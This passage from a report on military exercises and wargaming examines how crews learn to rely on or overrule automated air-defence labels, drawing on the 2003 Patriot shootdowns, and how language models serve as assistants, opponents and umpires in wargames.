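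Adding all seven frictions at once would probably make the exercise dramatic but uninformative, since nobody could tell which one had caused a mistake. The designer should also avoid accidental patterns. If the radio fails every time the software is about to mislabel a track, the crew will learn to distrust the software whenever the radio fails, which may be useless in real operations.

### Standing in for an AI system

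Exercises often have to represent software that doesn't exist yet or that the organisers can't obtain. One option is to use a working prototype. It makes real mistakes, which the other two methods may not reproduce, but it may also break down for reasons unrelated to the final product. In games, organisers can also use existing AI systems, as the NATO Joint Warfare Centre did in its first AI-enabled wargame experiment, which it describes in *From Strategy to Code* (2025).

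Alternatively, a controller hidden in another room can imitate the software by looking at the tracks and sending labels to the crew's screen. Designers of computer systems call this method "Wizard of Oz". It is cheap and lets designers try out an interface before they write any code. But people are slower than software and have common sense that it lacks. A controller who has overheard the telephone call about the damaged aircraft may label it friendly, although the real software would not have had that information. The controller should therefore receive only the data that the software would receive, and work from a script.

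Rules are the third option. The conference at the Army War College collected many ideas for rules that would give one side the benefits of AI without using any. Breaking Defense lists the following, among others:

- more time for each move, to represent faster thinking
- more players, or suggestions from the internet, to represent a wider range of strategies
- current information, while the other side sees old positions
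- orders that take effect at once, while the other side waits a turn or two

Each rule is easy to apply, but together they represent AI mainly as an advantage. None of them makes the software give wrong answers with high confidence. This may be partly because the conference participants wanted to show senior leaders what military AI could do. One said that "the money will follow" once they saw it. The journalist who wrote the article also took part, at the Army's expense, and contributed some of the ideas. A game that assumes AI's benefits can help players explore how to use them, but it cannot provide evidence that they exist.

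RAND's researchers tried to include weaknesses as well. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game about ground combat by changing its rules and the statistics that decide the results of engagements. Participants played a baseline game and an AI game, with a US force of about company size (typically one or two hundred soldiers) against a Russian force.

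Under the rules, people could operate some combat vehicles remotely, others could fight autonomously, and AI could improve a vehicle crew's awareness of its surroundings. The enemy could also use countermeasures such as jamming. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in a journal version with the same title, explain that they based the rules partly on the US Army's plans. They went beyond those plans by including vehicles that could find, identify and attack targets without human intervention.

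The remotely operated vehicles had clear disadvantages compared with both the autonomous and the crewed ones, and the enemy could easily exploit these weaknesses. Players used robotic vehicles as armed scouts, and often openly as bait. The Russian side could stay in place because reconnaissance and artillery were relatively limited.

Some of these findings deserve more weight than others. The vehicle's vulnerability to jamming is unsurprising when the rules give it a radio link and the enemy a jammer, and this finding depends heavily on how strong the designers made the jamming. The passive Russian defence depends on the forces in the scenario. The use of robots as bait is more interesting, because the players themselves chose to respond that way to a vehicle with nobody inside. But a real commander who had to account for the loss of an expensive vehicle might be less willing to sacrifice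 it.

Two games are also too few to measure what AI added. Players discussed the vehicles during play and changed how they used them, so differences between the games could reflect learning as well as technology. Tarraf and colleagues saw these discussions as part of the games' purpose. Operators and engineers could identify the limitations that would keep commanders from accepting a vehicle, and turn those limitations into technical requirements.

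The umpire could also use rules hidden from the crew to simulate the air-defence software. Suppose the software should mislabel an average of six tracks out of sixty. The umpire could give every track a 10 per cent chance of a wrong label, or give ten slow, low-flying tracks a 40 per cent chance and the other fifty a 4 per cent chance. Both rules produce six errors on average (10 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.04 = 6), but only the second lets the crew discover that the software is less reliable on slow, low-flying tracks.

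### Five injects for an air-defence crew

The table below sets out a two-hour simulator session for the crew defending the port. The software processes about sixty tracks, most of them routine, so that the injects don't stand out. The times and points are illustrative, and a real exercise would base its deadlines on the equipment.

| Inject | Purpose | Expected behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
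| One radar's data arrives 20 seconds late, and one aircraft appears as two tracks | To see whether the crew notices old data | Compare the times of the reports and tell the team which radar to discount | 2: within a minute; 1: later, but before firing at the false track; 0: fires at it or never notices |
| The software labels a damaged friendly aircraft hostile; a neighbouring base knows who it is | To practise overruling a wrong label (a seeded error) | Hold fire and telephone the base | 2: holds fire and confirms the identity in time; 1: holds fire without checking; 0: fires |
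| A missile follows an airliner's usual route; the software correctly labels it hostile | To practise accepting a correct label that looks wrong | Check the flight schedule and speed, then fire before the deadline | 2: checks and fires in time; 1: fires in time without checking; 0: fires too late or not at all |
| Jamming cuts the voice link to headquarters during an attack | To see whether the crew can work without new orders | Try the backup link and follow the standing orders on when to fire | 2: does both; 1: does one; 0: does neither |
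| A text message in headquarters' name orders a ceasefire, but without the required code | To practise detecting deception | Ask for the code and continue under existing orders until headquarters replies | 2: does both; 1: asks for the code but stops firing meanwhile; 0: obeys without asking |

The second and third injects should be used together. Without the missile, a crew that rejected every hostile label without checking would outscore a crew that accepted every label without checking, by 1 point to 0 on the damaged aircraft. The missile reverses those scores, so each crew would earn one point out of four across the two injects. A crew that checked both tracks and decided correctly would earn all four.

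The assessors should report the five scores separately. If they combined them into a total out of ten, shooting down a friendly aircraft would lose a team no more points than overlooking a late radar feed, even though it is a far more serious mistake. The instructor can also use the separate scores to decide what the team should practise next.

A trial run with a crew that won't take part in the exercise itself can expose poor injects. If the trial crew asks for the code only because a controller sounded nervous on the telephone, the designer needs a better actor or a written message. If the crew never finds the neighbouring base's number, the inject tests only whether the crew can find a telephone number. If the crew finishes every task with time to spare, the deadlines are probably too generous to show whether it would still check the software's labels in a real raid.

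## Training people when to rely on the machine and when to overrule it

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US crews operating Patriot, the Army's main air and missile defence system, carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Army psychologist John Hawley counts all nine as successes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Both times the software had reported a hostile missile where there was none, and nobody stopped the engagement.

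The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counts only eight of the nine successes as confirmed and calls the other probable. It also reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,500 for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. If the software had given just one false missile warning per 4,500 sorties, about half of its missile warnings would have been false. A crew could therefore be right that the software hardly ever mislabelled an aircraft and still be wrong to fire on every warning.

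### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence.

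The software recognised missiles partly by the way they flew. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than just those Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the battery's query, but it had a fault that the crew didn't know about. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used, although if the transponder had no power, it might not have answered that one either.

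The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the air traffic would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. Waiting might have helped too, since the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

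The British inquiry says the crew could have waited about a minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. In a minute, a well-trained crew could at least have called the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds it could have done little except follow habit. The inquiry had the flight recorder and witness statements, so its figure probably deserves more weight.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted every target checked again before Patriot fired. In semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that units tried to ensure the second check by staying in automatic mode but putting their launchers on standby, which prevented the system from firing.

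On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had engaged.

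In Hawley's view, the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators largely agreed about the Tornado, finding that the crew had followed existing procedures. For the F/A-18, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not say how. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not calling off the engagement after launch, a recommendation Hawley attributes to hindsight. Without more detail on the broken procedures, it is hard to choose between these accounts, and both could be partly right, since people sometimes break a procedure because nobody taught them what it was for.

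Practice at spotting wrong labels might have saved the Tornado. It would have done less for the F/A-18, because the tactical director misunderstood what mode the system was in and what his own order would do. People who supervise a machine need training in predicting how it will act, as well as in judging whether its output is correct.

### Why the Army's inquiry criticised rote drills

The Army's board of inquiry criticised pre-war training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. It concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, explain that the Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up their equipment. Drills suit equipment setup because the steps come in a fixed order and an instructor can check each one. But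 if crews were drilled to respond to an anti-radiation missile by reading the label, sending the query and firing if there was no reply, they could follow the drill perfectly and still shoot down the Tornado.

The British inquiry made a similar criticism. The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising general types of threat rather than on false alarms or the threat from Iraq. Patriot crews also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

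The Army's certification system made these gaps easy to miss. Crews could qualify at the entry level by handling situations where everything was what it appeared to be. People in the Patriot units told Hawley's team that the certificate amounted to a learner's permit.

Operational tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, training and procedures never included this information, so crews could not learn which classifications to double-check. Hawley argues that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

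### Hawley's account of expertise

In 2004, Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory investigated the human side of the shootdowns for Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss. Vane wanted to know how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train. Hawley had a stake in the findings, because he had warned against using the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and his team later promoted the training it recommended. But the inquiries reached similar conclusions about the training.

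Hawley and Mares think the crews lacked expertise, by which they mean a combination of knowledge, skill and experience. They draw on the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experts decide under time pressure. An expert notices cues, recognises a familiar pattern and recalls an action that worked before. The expert then imagines carrying it out to check that it would work this time. This step requires a mental model, an understanding of how the system and the situation work.

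The Tornado was flying at the published speed and height for returning to its base. An experienced operator who knew those procedures might have recognised an aircraft coming in to land, and wondered why a missile would fly that way. A novice who had practised only the drill would have seen a missile symbol and no reply to the query.

Hawley and Mares recommend training crews in two stages. A crew should first practice ordinary situations until it handles them reliably, which gives it what they call routine expertise. It then needs to develop adaptive expertise, the ability to recognize an unusual situation and work out what to do. They warn that crews who stop after the first stage keep applying their usual procedures when the situation has changed.

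Their most expensive proposal is simply more time. They use an estimate by the psychologist Donald Norman that a beginner needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to reach the lowest level of expertise in a complex job. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compare how long it takes to qualify for several similar jobs:

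| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

All four figures include time spent learning on the job. The comparison shows that US crews trained for an unusually short time, but it does not show that longer training prevents mistakes. The Israeli and civilian programmes also differ in how they select people, how often they test them and how much work they do in simulators. Hawley and colleagues say that neither programme necessarily has the right answer.

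Hawley and Mares also want crews to practise hard cases under an expert coach, who tells them at once why a decision was right or wrong. The Defense Science Board had called for confusing scenarios with surprises that crews are not told about beforehand. Hawley and Mares agree, but they warn against simply adding the incidents of 2003 to the syllabus, because crews may treat them as a complete list of what can go wrong. A scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, since people recognise it and start playing to win.

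Hawley and colleagues leave open whether beginners should see the software's labels at all. If the software filters the radar picture from the first day, beginners may never learn which cues distinguish an aircraft from a missile, and then they have nothing to check a label against. A trial could have half the trainees identify tracks without labels for the first few weeks, then compare how well both groups catch wrong labels later.

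The Army tried part of the programme. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley describes a demonstration in which soldiers from a Patriot unit trained with purpose-built lessons and expert instructors. He reports positive results but gives no figures, and his own team helped design the training. Units could afterwards buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. It also kept moving soldiers to new posts before they had time to become experts.

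### What happened in later tests

The Army developed a software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the problems the war had exposed. Between autumn 2005 and summer 2006, Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for the upgrade's test. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach the required standards. Hawley writes that during the test, shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still far too frequent.

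The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that the upgrade increased some operators' workload and demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The test also had only one of the simulators that feed realistic targets to Patriot hardware, and DOT&E noted that the Army could not robustly evaluate a whole battalion without a second one.

These results show that the new software had not removed the problem, but not how well it would have worked with a competent crew, because this crew had missed its own training targets. Kass complains that operators in military experiments often have too little practice with the new equipment, and the same was true of this test, which was supposed to inform the Army's decision on fielding the software. Hawley says that the request to release the software mostly ignored the problems with human performance.

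Later evidence supports this. In 2011 Hawley quoted the Pentagon's test director, who had concluded from the latest Patriot test that the system needed more expertise than the Army's standard required. This was probably the test of the next upgrade, which DOT&E places in fiscal year 2010. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and was teaching operators how to query the system about its labels. But Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before, and that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He and Mares had predicted this for crews who learn a list of known surprises. Hawley does not say how often the incidents happened, so they may have become rarer.

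### Causes that training could not fix

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss, and crew training was only part of one of them. The others included the software's broad criteria, the rules for opening fire, the missing identification codes, the faulty transponder and the aircraft's assigned route. The inquiry concluded that a working transponder would have prevented the engagement, regardless of how poorly the crew had been trained.

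The Defense Science Board also put much of the blame elsewhere. The electronic identification system had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Navy ships did not share their radar pictures as well as people assumed, which could leave a battery isolated. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a more recent shootdown that many problems, some of them systemic, also combined to cause.

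A focus on training can delay other fixes. Hawley found that when earlier Patriot tests revealed problems with human performance, the people responsible for the system often called them training issues that units could deal with later, but mostly nobody did. One useful change after 2003 was an equipment setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement without the confusion of putting launchers on standby. It would have stopped the accidental launch at the F/A-18, but would not have saved the Tornado if the crew had believed the label and consented.

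### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Hawley's team called the crews' behaviour automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct output. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, forbade them to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot units shot down no more friendly aircraft in the campaign. But a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly to ask permission, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles came.

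A crew can cause the same problem by insisting on checking everything. Hawley argues that operators who don't let the automation do enough on its own will be overwhelmed in a raid by many missiles at once.

Appropriate reliance requires a crew to distinguish the machine's right outputs from its wrong ones, not simply to reject a fixed share of them. Hawley and colleagues review several studies of what makes this difficult. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found that people check the underlying information less carefully when a machine recommends a decision. They also describe an irony of automation: the more reliable a machine is, the more harm it does when it fails. Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder found that people can manage an imperfect machine if someone warns them how it tends to fail, but that a machine that is right less than 75 per cent of the time is worse than none. That threshold presumably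 depends on the task and on how well people do it unaided.

Other researchers in the review recommend teaching people when to trust the machine and when to be suspicious of it. Trainees need to know how reliable the machine is, why it fails and which conditions make failure more likely. Information alone may not be enough, since the model cards in the surveillance game changed how people used the AI agent without significantly raising their scores. Hawley and colleagues are unsure whether even well-prepared operators can judge when to trust the machine under pressure, and list this as a research question.

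An invented example shows why total accuracy is a poor measure of reliance. A machine gives 100 outputs, 90 right and 10 wrong. A crew reviews them before training and a similar set afterwards. The crew corrects every wrong output it rejects and introduces an error whenever it rejects a right one.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 88 | 84 |
| Right outputs rejected | 2 | 6 |
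| Wrong outputs accepted | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 3 | 7 |
| Correct final decisions | 88 + 3 = 91 | 84 + 7 = 91 |

The score is 91 both times, only one point above the machine's score alone, even though the crew's behaviour has changed a great deal. The crew used to catch 30 per cent of the wrong outputs and now catches 70 per cent, but it also rejects 7 per cent of the right outputs, up from 2 per cent.

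Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose all 100 outputs are hostile labels. Accepting a wrong one means shooting at a friendly aircraft, and rejecting a right one means letting a missile through. Because of the training, people shoot at four fewer friendly aircraft but let four more missiles through. The training was worthwhile if hitting a friendly aircraft is worse than missing a missile. That might be true when the missile is heading for open desert, but not when it is heading for a crowded port.

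In this example, the crew has become better at judging the outputs as well as more suspicious of them. It rejects 13 outputs after training, compared with 5 before. If it had picked the extra eight at random from the 95 that it used to accept, it would have caught only about 0.6 more wrong ones on average (8 × 7 ÷ 95), but it caught four more. The same result from a real crew would be weak evidence of improvement, because each test included only ten wrong outputs. If training had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up in about 18 per cent of such comparisons.

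The result also depends on the assumption that the crew corrects every wrong output it rejects, but an operator who knows that a label is wrong may not know what the track really is. If the crew corrects only half of the wrong outputs it rejects, training lowers its total accuracy from an average of 89.5 to 87.5.

### Rare errors and seeded errors

Many machines are wrong much less often than one time in ten, so crews get few errors to practise on. If a machine has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong on each recommendation, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 recommendations will contain no errors (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A crew would need about 300 recommendations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one error. With sixty tracks in a two-hour session, it would take about 33 hours of practice, on average, to see ten.

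This assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often come in groups, for example when the software mislabels every aircraft on a new route. For the same average error rate, grouping makes a crew more likely to finish training without seeing an error.

Organisers can solve this problem with seeded errors, which are mistakes they plant to see whether people catch them. The damaged friendly aircraft in the port scenario is one. Ten seeded errors among 100 recommendations give the crew plenty of practice and the instructor something to discuss in the after-action review.

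The disadvantage is that the crew will probably be more watchful in the exercise than in service, because it soon discovers that one label in ten is wrong and may guess that the organisers have planted mistakes. A high catch rate in such a session is therefore weak evidence of how the crew would perform during the 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom that worried Vane.

Watchfulness can also do harm if it carries over into service. Suppose the crew in the example keeps accepting and rejecting recommendations at the same rates, but now works with a machine that makes 10 errors in 1,000.

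| | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 0 | 990 |
| Crew before training | 3 | 22 | 971 |
| Crew after training | 7 | 66 | 931 |

The trained crew catches four more errors than the untrained one, but rejects 44 more correct outputs. The training is justified only if catching an error is worth at least 11 mistaken rejections. When the machine made ten errors in 100 outputs, catching an error only had to be worth one mistaken rejection. In practice, the crew would probably become less wary as it got used to the better machine. It would then reject fewer correct outputs but also catch fewer errors.

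Seeded errors have other drawbacks. They have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, or people will learn to spot the planted ones. The crew may blame the software for every error if nobody explains afterwards which ones were planted. Organisers also can't plant a failure that nobody has thought of. Hawley and colleagues cite the engineer Jens Rasmussen's point that an abnormal event becomes routine once it enters the training programme. Planting errors in a live air-defence system could kill someone, so crews have to meet them in simulators or closely controlled exercises.

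A sensible remedy is to separate practice from checking. Practice sessions can contain many seeded errors, as long as the instructor tells the crew that errors are much rarer in real operations. They should also include correct outputs that look wrong, like the missile on the airliner's route. To check whether a crew stays alert, organisers can plant a single error late in a long, ordinary watch, and sometimes plant none, so that crews can't just wait for it. One crew's response to one error reveals almost nothing about that crew, but the same check with forty crews would give a useful estimate for the whole force. This would take hundreds of hours of simulator time, and crews that had been checked would have to keep the set-up secret from the others.

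Teaching crews where errors tend to occur may help more than asking them to be vigilant all the time, which Hawley considers unrealistic. The umpire's rule made the port's software less reliable on ten slow, low-flying tracks out of sixty. A crew that knew this could check only those ten and still examine two-thirds of the wrong labels on average. But someone first has to test the software hard enough to find such a pattern, and a crew that learned it too well might stop looking at the other fifty tracks, where the remaining errors are.

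### Whether trust ratings predict correct reliance

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a machine, as in the study of fighter pilots, which is much easier than planting errors. Hawley and colleagues cite research by Lee and Moray showing that operators who have a choice will avoid a system they do not trust, so a trust rating may help to predict whether people will switch a new system on. Patriot crews had no such choice, and what mattered was which of the system's labels they accepted.

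A single rating cannot capture that. A crew that accepted 87 of the 100 outputs at random might well report the same level of trust as the trained crew in the example, which also accepted 87. On average, though, it would accept 78 right outputs and 9 wrong ones, and make about 80 correct decisions compared with the trained crew's 91.

Changes in trust are equally hard to interpret. In the example, the crew's trust would probably fall during training because the crew would notice machine errors it had been missing. An instructor who wanted trust ratings to rise would count this as a failure. Before the war, the Army encouraged its Patriot crews to trust the system without question, and those crews would presumably have rated it highly.

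A simulator could also estimate trust continuously, from repeated ratings or from where operators look and which controls they press. The estimate would be useful if it warned the instructor that a crew was about to accept a wrong recommendation. To test this, researchers could record the estimate just before each recommendation and compare it with what the crew does next, separately for right and wrong recommendations. If the estimate rises before every acceptance, whether the recommendation is right or wrong, it measures only the crew's willingness to accept recommendations. Researchers would also need to test the estimate on crews whose data they had not used to develop it.

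The score should also do better than simpler measures, such as how often operators check a track's details before they accept its label. Patriot operators now learn to make such checks, and an instructor can count them directly. A high count isn't always good, though, since an operator who checks every track may run out of time to fire at the missile.

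## AI as assistant, opponent and umpire in wargames

AI systems in wargames may advise the players, play the enemy or decide what the players' moves achieve. Most of this work can't be marked simply right or wrong, and experts can disagree about whether the advice was good, the enemy realistic or the ruling fair. Air-defence labels are easier to assess, because each is either right or wrong and an instructor can count how many wrong ones a crew accepts.

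Many recent games use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, because they can respond to moves the rules don't cover. A single program, such as Snow Globe, can fill all three roles. Snow Globe was built by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. It can advise players, act as an ally or enemy, write injects (events introduced during play) and judge outcomes. It can also play whole games without people.

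### Assistant

In April 2025, In-Q-Tel and the CIA ran a game in which six people worked out a response to a crisis between countries with invented names. The players first chose AI assistants from six personas, which are character descriptions that the software adds to the language model's instructions (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025, *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*). The Pacifist favoured the least aggressive course of action and the Aggressor the most aggressive. The Tactician concentrated on immediate problems and the Strategist on long-term ones. Of the other two, one offered detailed plans and the other the big picture.

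The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the persona, a little background on the invented countries and whatever the player typed. Its answers ranged from a single line to more than 1,000 words. Players used it to find their way into the scenario, look up facts, get explanations, compare courses of action, put information in order, and draft or polish their recommendations. (Some military AI tools go further and draft the courses of action themselves.)

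Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average in a survey afterwards. Everyone who answered agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate". Three-quarters said it had helped them or their team achieve their goals, and the same share said it had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Half thought it could handle ambiguous prompts, and the rest were neutral.

These figures cannot come from all six players, because three-quarters of six is 4.5 people, and six whole-number ratings cannot add up to the 25.5 needed for an average of 4.25. The figures fit four respondents, whose ratings would add up to 17. If so, "three-quarters" means three people, and the survey is missing two players' opinions.

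Even six complete answers would have shown only what the players thought of their assistants, because nobody played without one and nobody scored the quality of the strategies. A course of action that a player had not considered may be better than the player's own ideas, or the player may have been right to ignore it.

The players' behaviour gives some reason for caution. Only the player with the most experience of writing prompts asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning. The others may have known enough to recognise a wrong answer, but they may also have judged accuracy by how plausible the answers sounded.

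Brennan and colleagues regard hallucination, a language model's tendency to make up plausible facts, as a benefit in wargames. It let GPT-4o fill in the politics of fictional countries. But the assistants mixed invented material with real-world context, and at least one player asked about Ukraine. Players cannot easily tell which made-up details belong to the scenario and which are mistakes about the real world. If the game is also supposed to prepare intelligence officers to work with AI, it gives them practice in accepting the mistakes along with the scenario details.

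The choice of persona can mislead too. One player asked the Aggressor for military options and got a detailed list. Someone who already favours force may mistake such a list for independent support. The underlying model can also counteract the persona. In earlier tests, Snow Globe used Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, whose responses often favoured negotiation even when the persona called for something else.

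The organisers probably learned more than the players did. In a trial before the April game, they surveyed participants about what they wanted and built each of them a personalised assistant, but the assistants behaved much alike. Participants also expected Mistral 7B to work like a search engine and became frustrated when it didn't. For the April game, the organisers therefore switched to GPT-4o, wrote a user guide and offered a fixed set of contrasting personas. These lessons about introducing an assistant are useful whether or not it improves decisions.

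An uplift study like the one CSIS proposes could test that, as long as the experts grading the strategies did not know which teams had an assistant. Organisers could also assign the personas at random to measure how far the Aggressor pushes a team towards using force, and plant a few false facts in the assistant's answers to see who checks them.

### Opponent

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the scenario, in which Russia anchors a drilling platform with a naval escort near Svalbard, inside Norway's exclusive economic zone, and NATO has to decide whether this is a commercial venture or a military encroachment.

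ChatGPT received the same scenario information as the attachés, plus a prompt that assigned a weight to each Russian institution in the decision, with the largest for Putin's regime, and included a penalty for escalation. The penalty averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. NATO's moves could shift the weights slightly. If NATO used force, for instance, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. On each turn ChatGPT had to produce a single Russian decision, which could combine several actions, and a short rationale. A gamemaster checked the output for obvious errors but did not rewrite it.

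When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT, playing Russia, sent armed coastguard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged video footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began covert underwater operations. The attachés split between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. A commander would want to know about that split before a real crisis, and the players could learn something about their own alliance from the game even if the real Russia would have acted differently.

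The attachés and four outside experts on Russia then assessed how realistic the opponent had been. They recognised the mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable operations, but the experts found the behaviour too logical and measured. ChatGPT never made a nuclear threat, proposed a private call between leaders or did anything out of proportion. Its plans also ran without the supply problems and poor communication that hamper real Russian operations. Some participants thought the pressure rose step by step whatever NATO did.

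Wolfe attributes much of this to the prompt, which rewarded caution, described Russia as a set of institutions rather than one man's regime, and left out military intelligence. The prompt may also explain the successes, since Wolfe takes the steady pressure below the threshold of war as a sign that the weights worked. If they did, this behaviour is evidence of what the designers believed about Russia, and only indirectly of what Russia would do.

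ChatGPT also made factual mistakes that got past the gamemaster's check. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform by citing SOLAS, the 1974 convention on safety at sea, until the Latvian attaché pointed out that SOLAS does not provide for such zones. Elsewhere Wolfe counts a made-up legal justification, apparently the same one, among the opponent's successes, because it forced the allies to debate a response. A Russian diplomat might well make a false legal claim on purpose. But players need to know whether a false claim is a bluff or a software error, because they learn nothing about Russia from a software error.

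Wolfe concludes that ChatGPT did well at forcing the kind of hard choices that human experts playing Russia would have forced. No human team played Russia in the same scenario, so this conclusion rests on the reviewers' judgement of one game. Wolfe acknowledges that validating an AI opponent's behaviour is inherently difficult.

The US Marine Corps plans to test a different kind of opponent over many more games in its online "Mindgame" tournament, scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Service members, defence civilians and contractors will play against software from the company Strategy Robot. According to the official announcement, quoted in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026), the software follows no script and adjusts its strategy during play. No results had appeared by 4 December 2026.

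MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* sets out the rules of the contest. One scenario is a battle between two carrier strike groups, and the other involves drone swarms. Players must complete at least five games of each and may play more if enough software licences are available. The final score combines the averages of a player's five best games in each scenario.

This way of scoring rewards persistence as well as skill. Suppose a player never improves, and their scores vary randomly in a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The expected average of their best five scores is 50 after five games and about 62 after 20. Rising totals on the scoreboard therefore do not show that players are learning. To check for learning, the organisers would have to look at each player's scores in the order of play.

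Even real improvement may apply only to the opponent the player trained against. Suppose an AI opponent sends its drones in from the north in 80 per cent of games and from the south in the rest, and the player can defend only one side. After enough games the player learns to defend the north every time, and wins 80 per cent of them. With the same habit, the player would win only 50 per cent of games against an enemy who used both directions equally often, and none against an enemy who had noticed the habit and always attacked from the south. Because the player can learn the habit just from winning and losing, they may never become aware of the pattern, and will probably feel that they are getting better at air defence.

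Strategy Robot's method may reduce the problem. According to the announcement, the software uses computational game theory, which can be used to search for strategies that no opponent can exploit. In the drone example, the unexploitable strategy is to pick a side at random each time. The player then has no pattern to learn and wins half the games whatever they do. But a real enemy may prefer the north because its bases are there, and an unexploitable opponent gives players no practice in noticing such preferences. The software's strategy also depends on how realistic the simulation is. If the simulation makes one missile too accurate, both sides will learn to depend on that missile.

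Players will be able to discuss their games with a language model that uses the game data to point out strengths and weaknesses. This could speed up learning, but the data all come from games against the same opponent, Strategy Robot's software, so the advice may only help players exploit it sooner. To find out, the Marine Corps could have the top players and some newcomers face human officers in a scenario new to everyone. If the top players do no better than the newcomers, they have mostly learned how to beat the software.

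### Umpire

An AI umpire receives the players' moves, the rules and some account of the game so far. It returns a result, usually with a story about what happened.

Human umpires have long disagreed about how closely to follow rules. In early *Kriegsspiel*, umpires settled fights with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) explains the terms wargamers now use. In rigid adjudication the rules determine the result, and in free adjudication the umpire decides it. In semi-rigid adjudication the umpire starts from the result the rules give and may change it.

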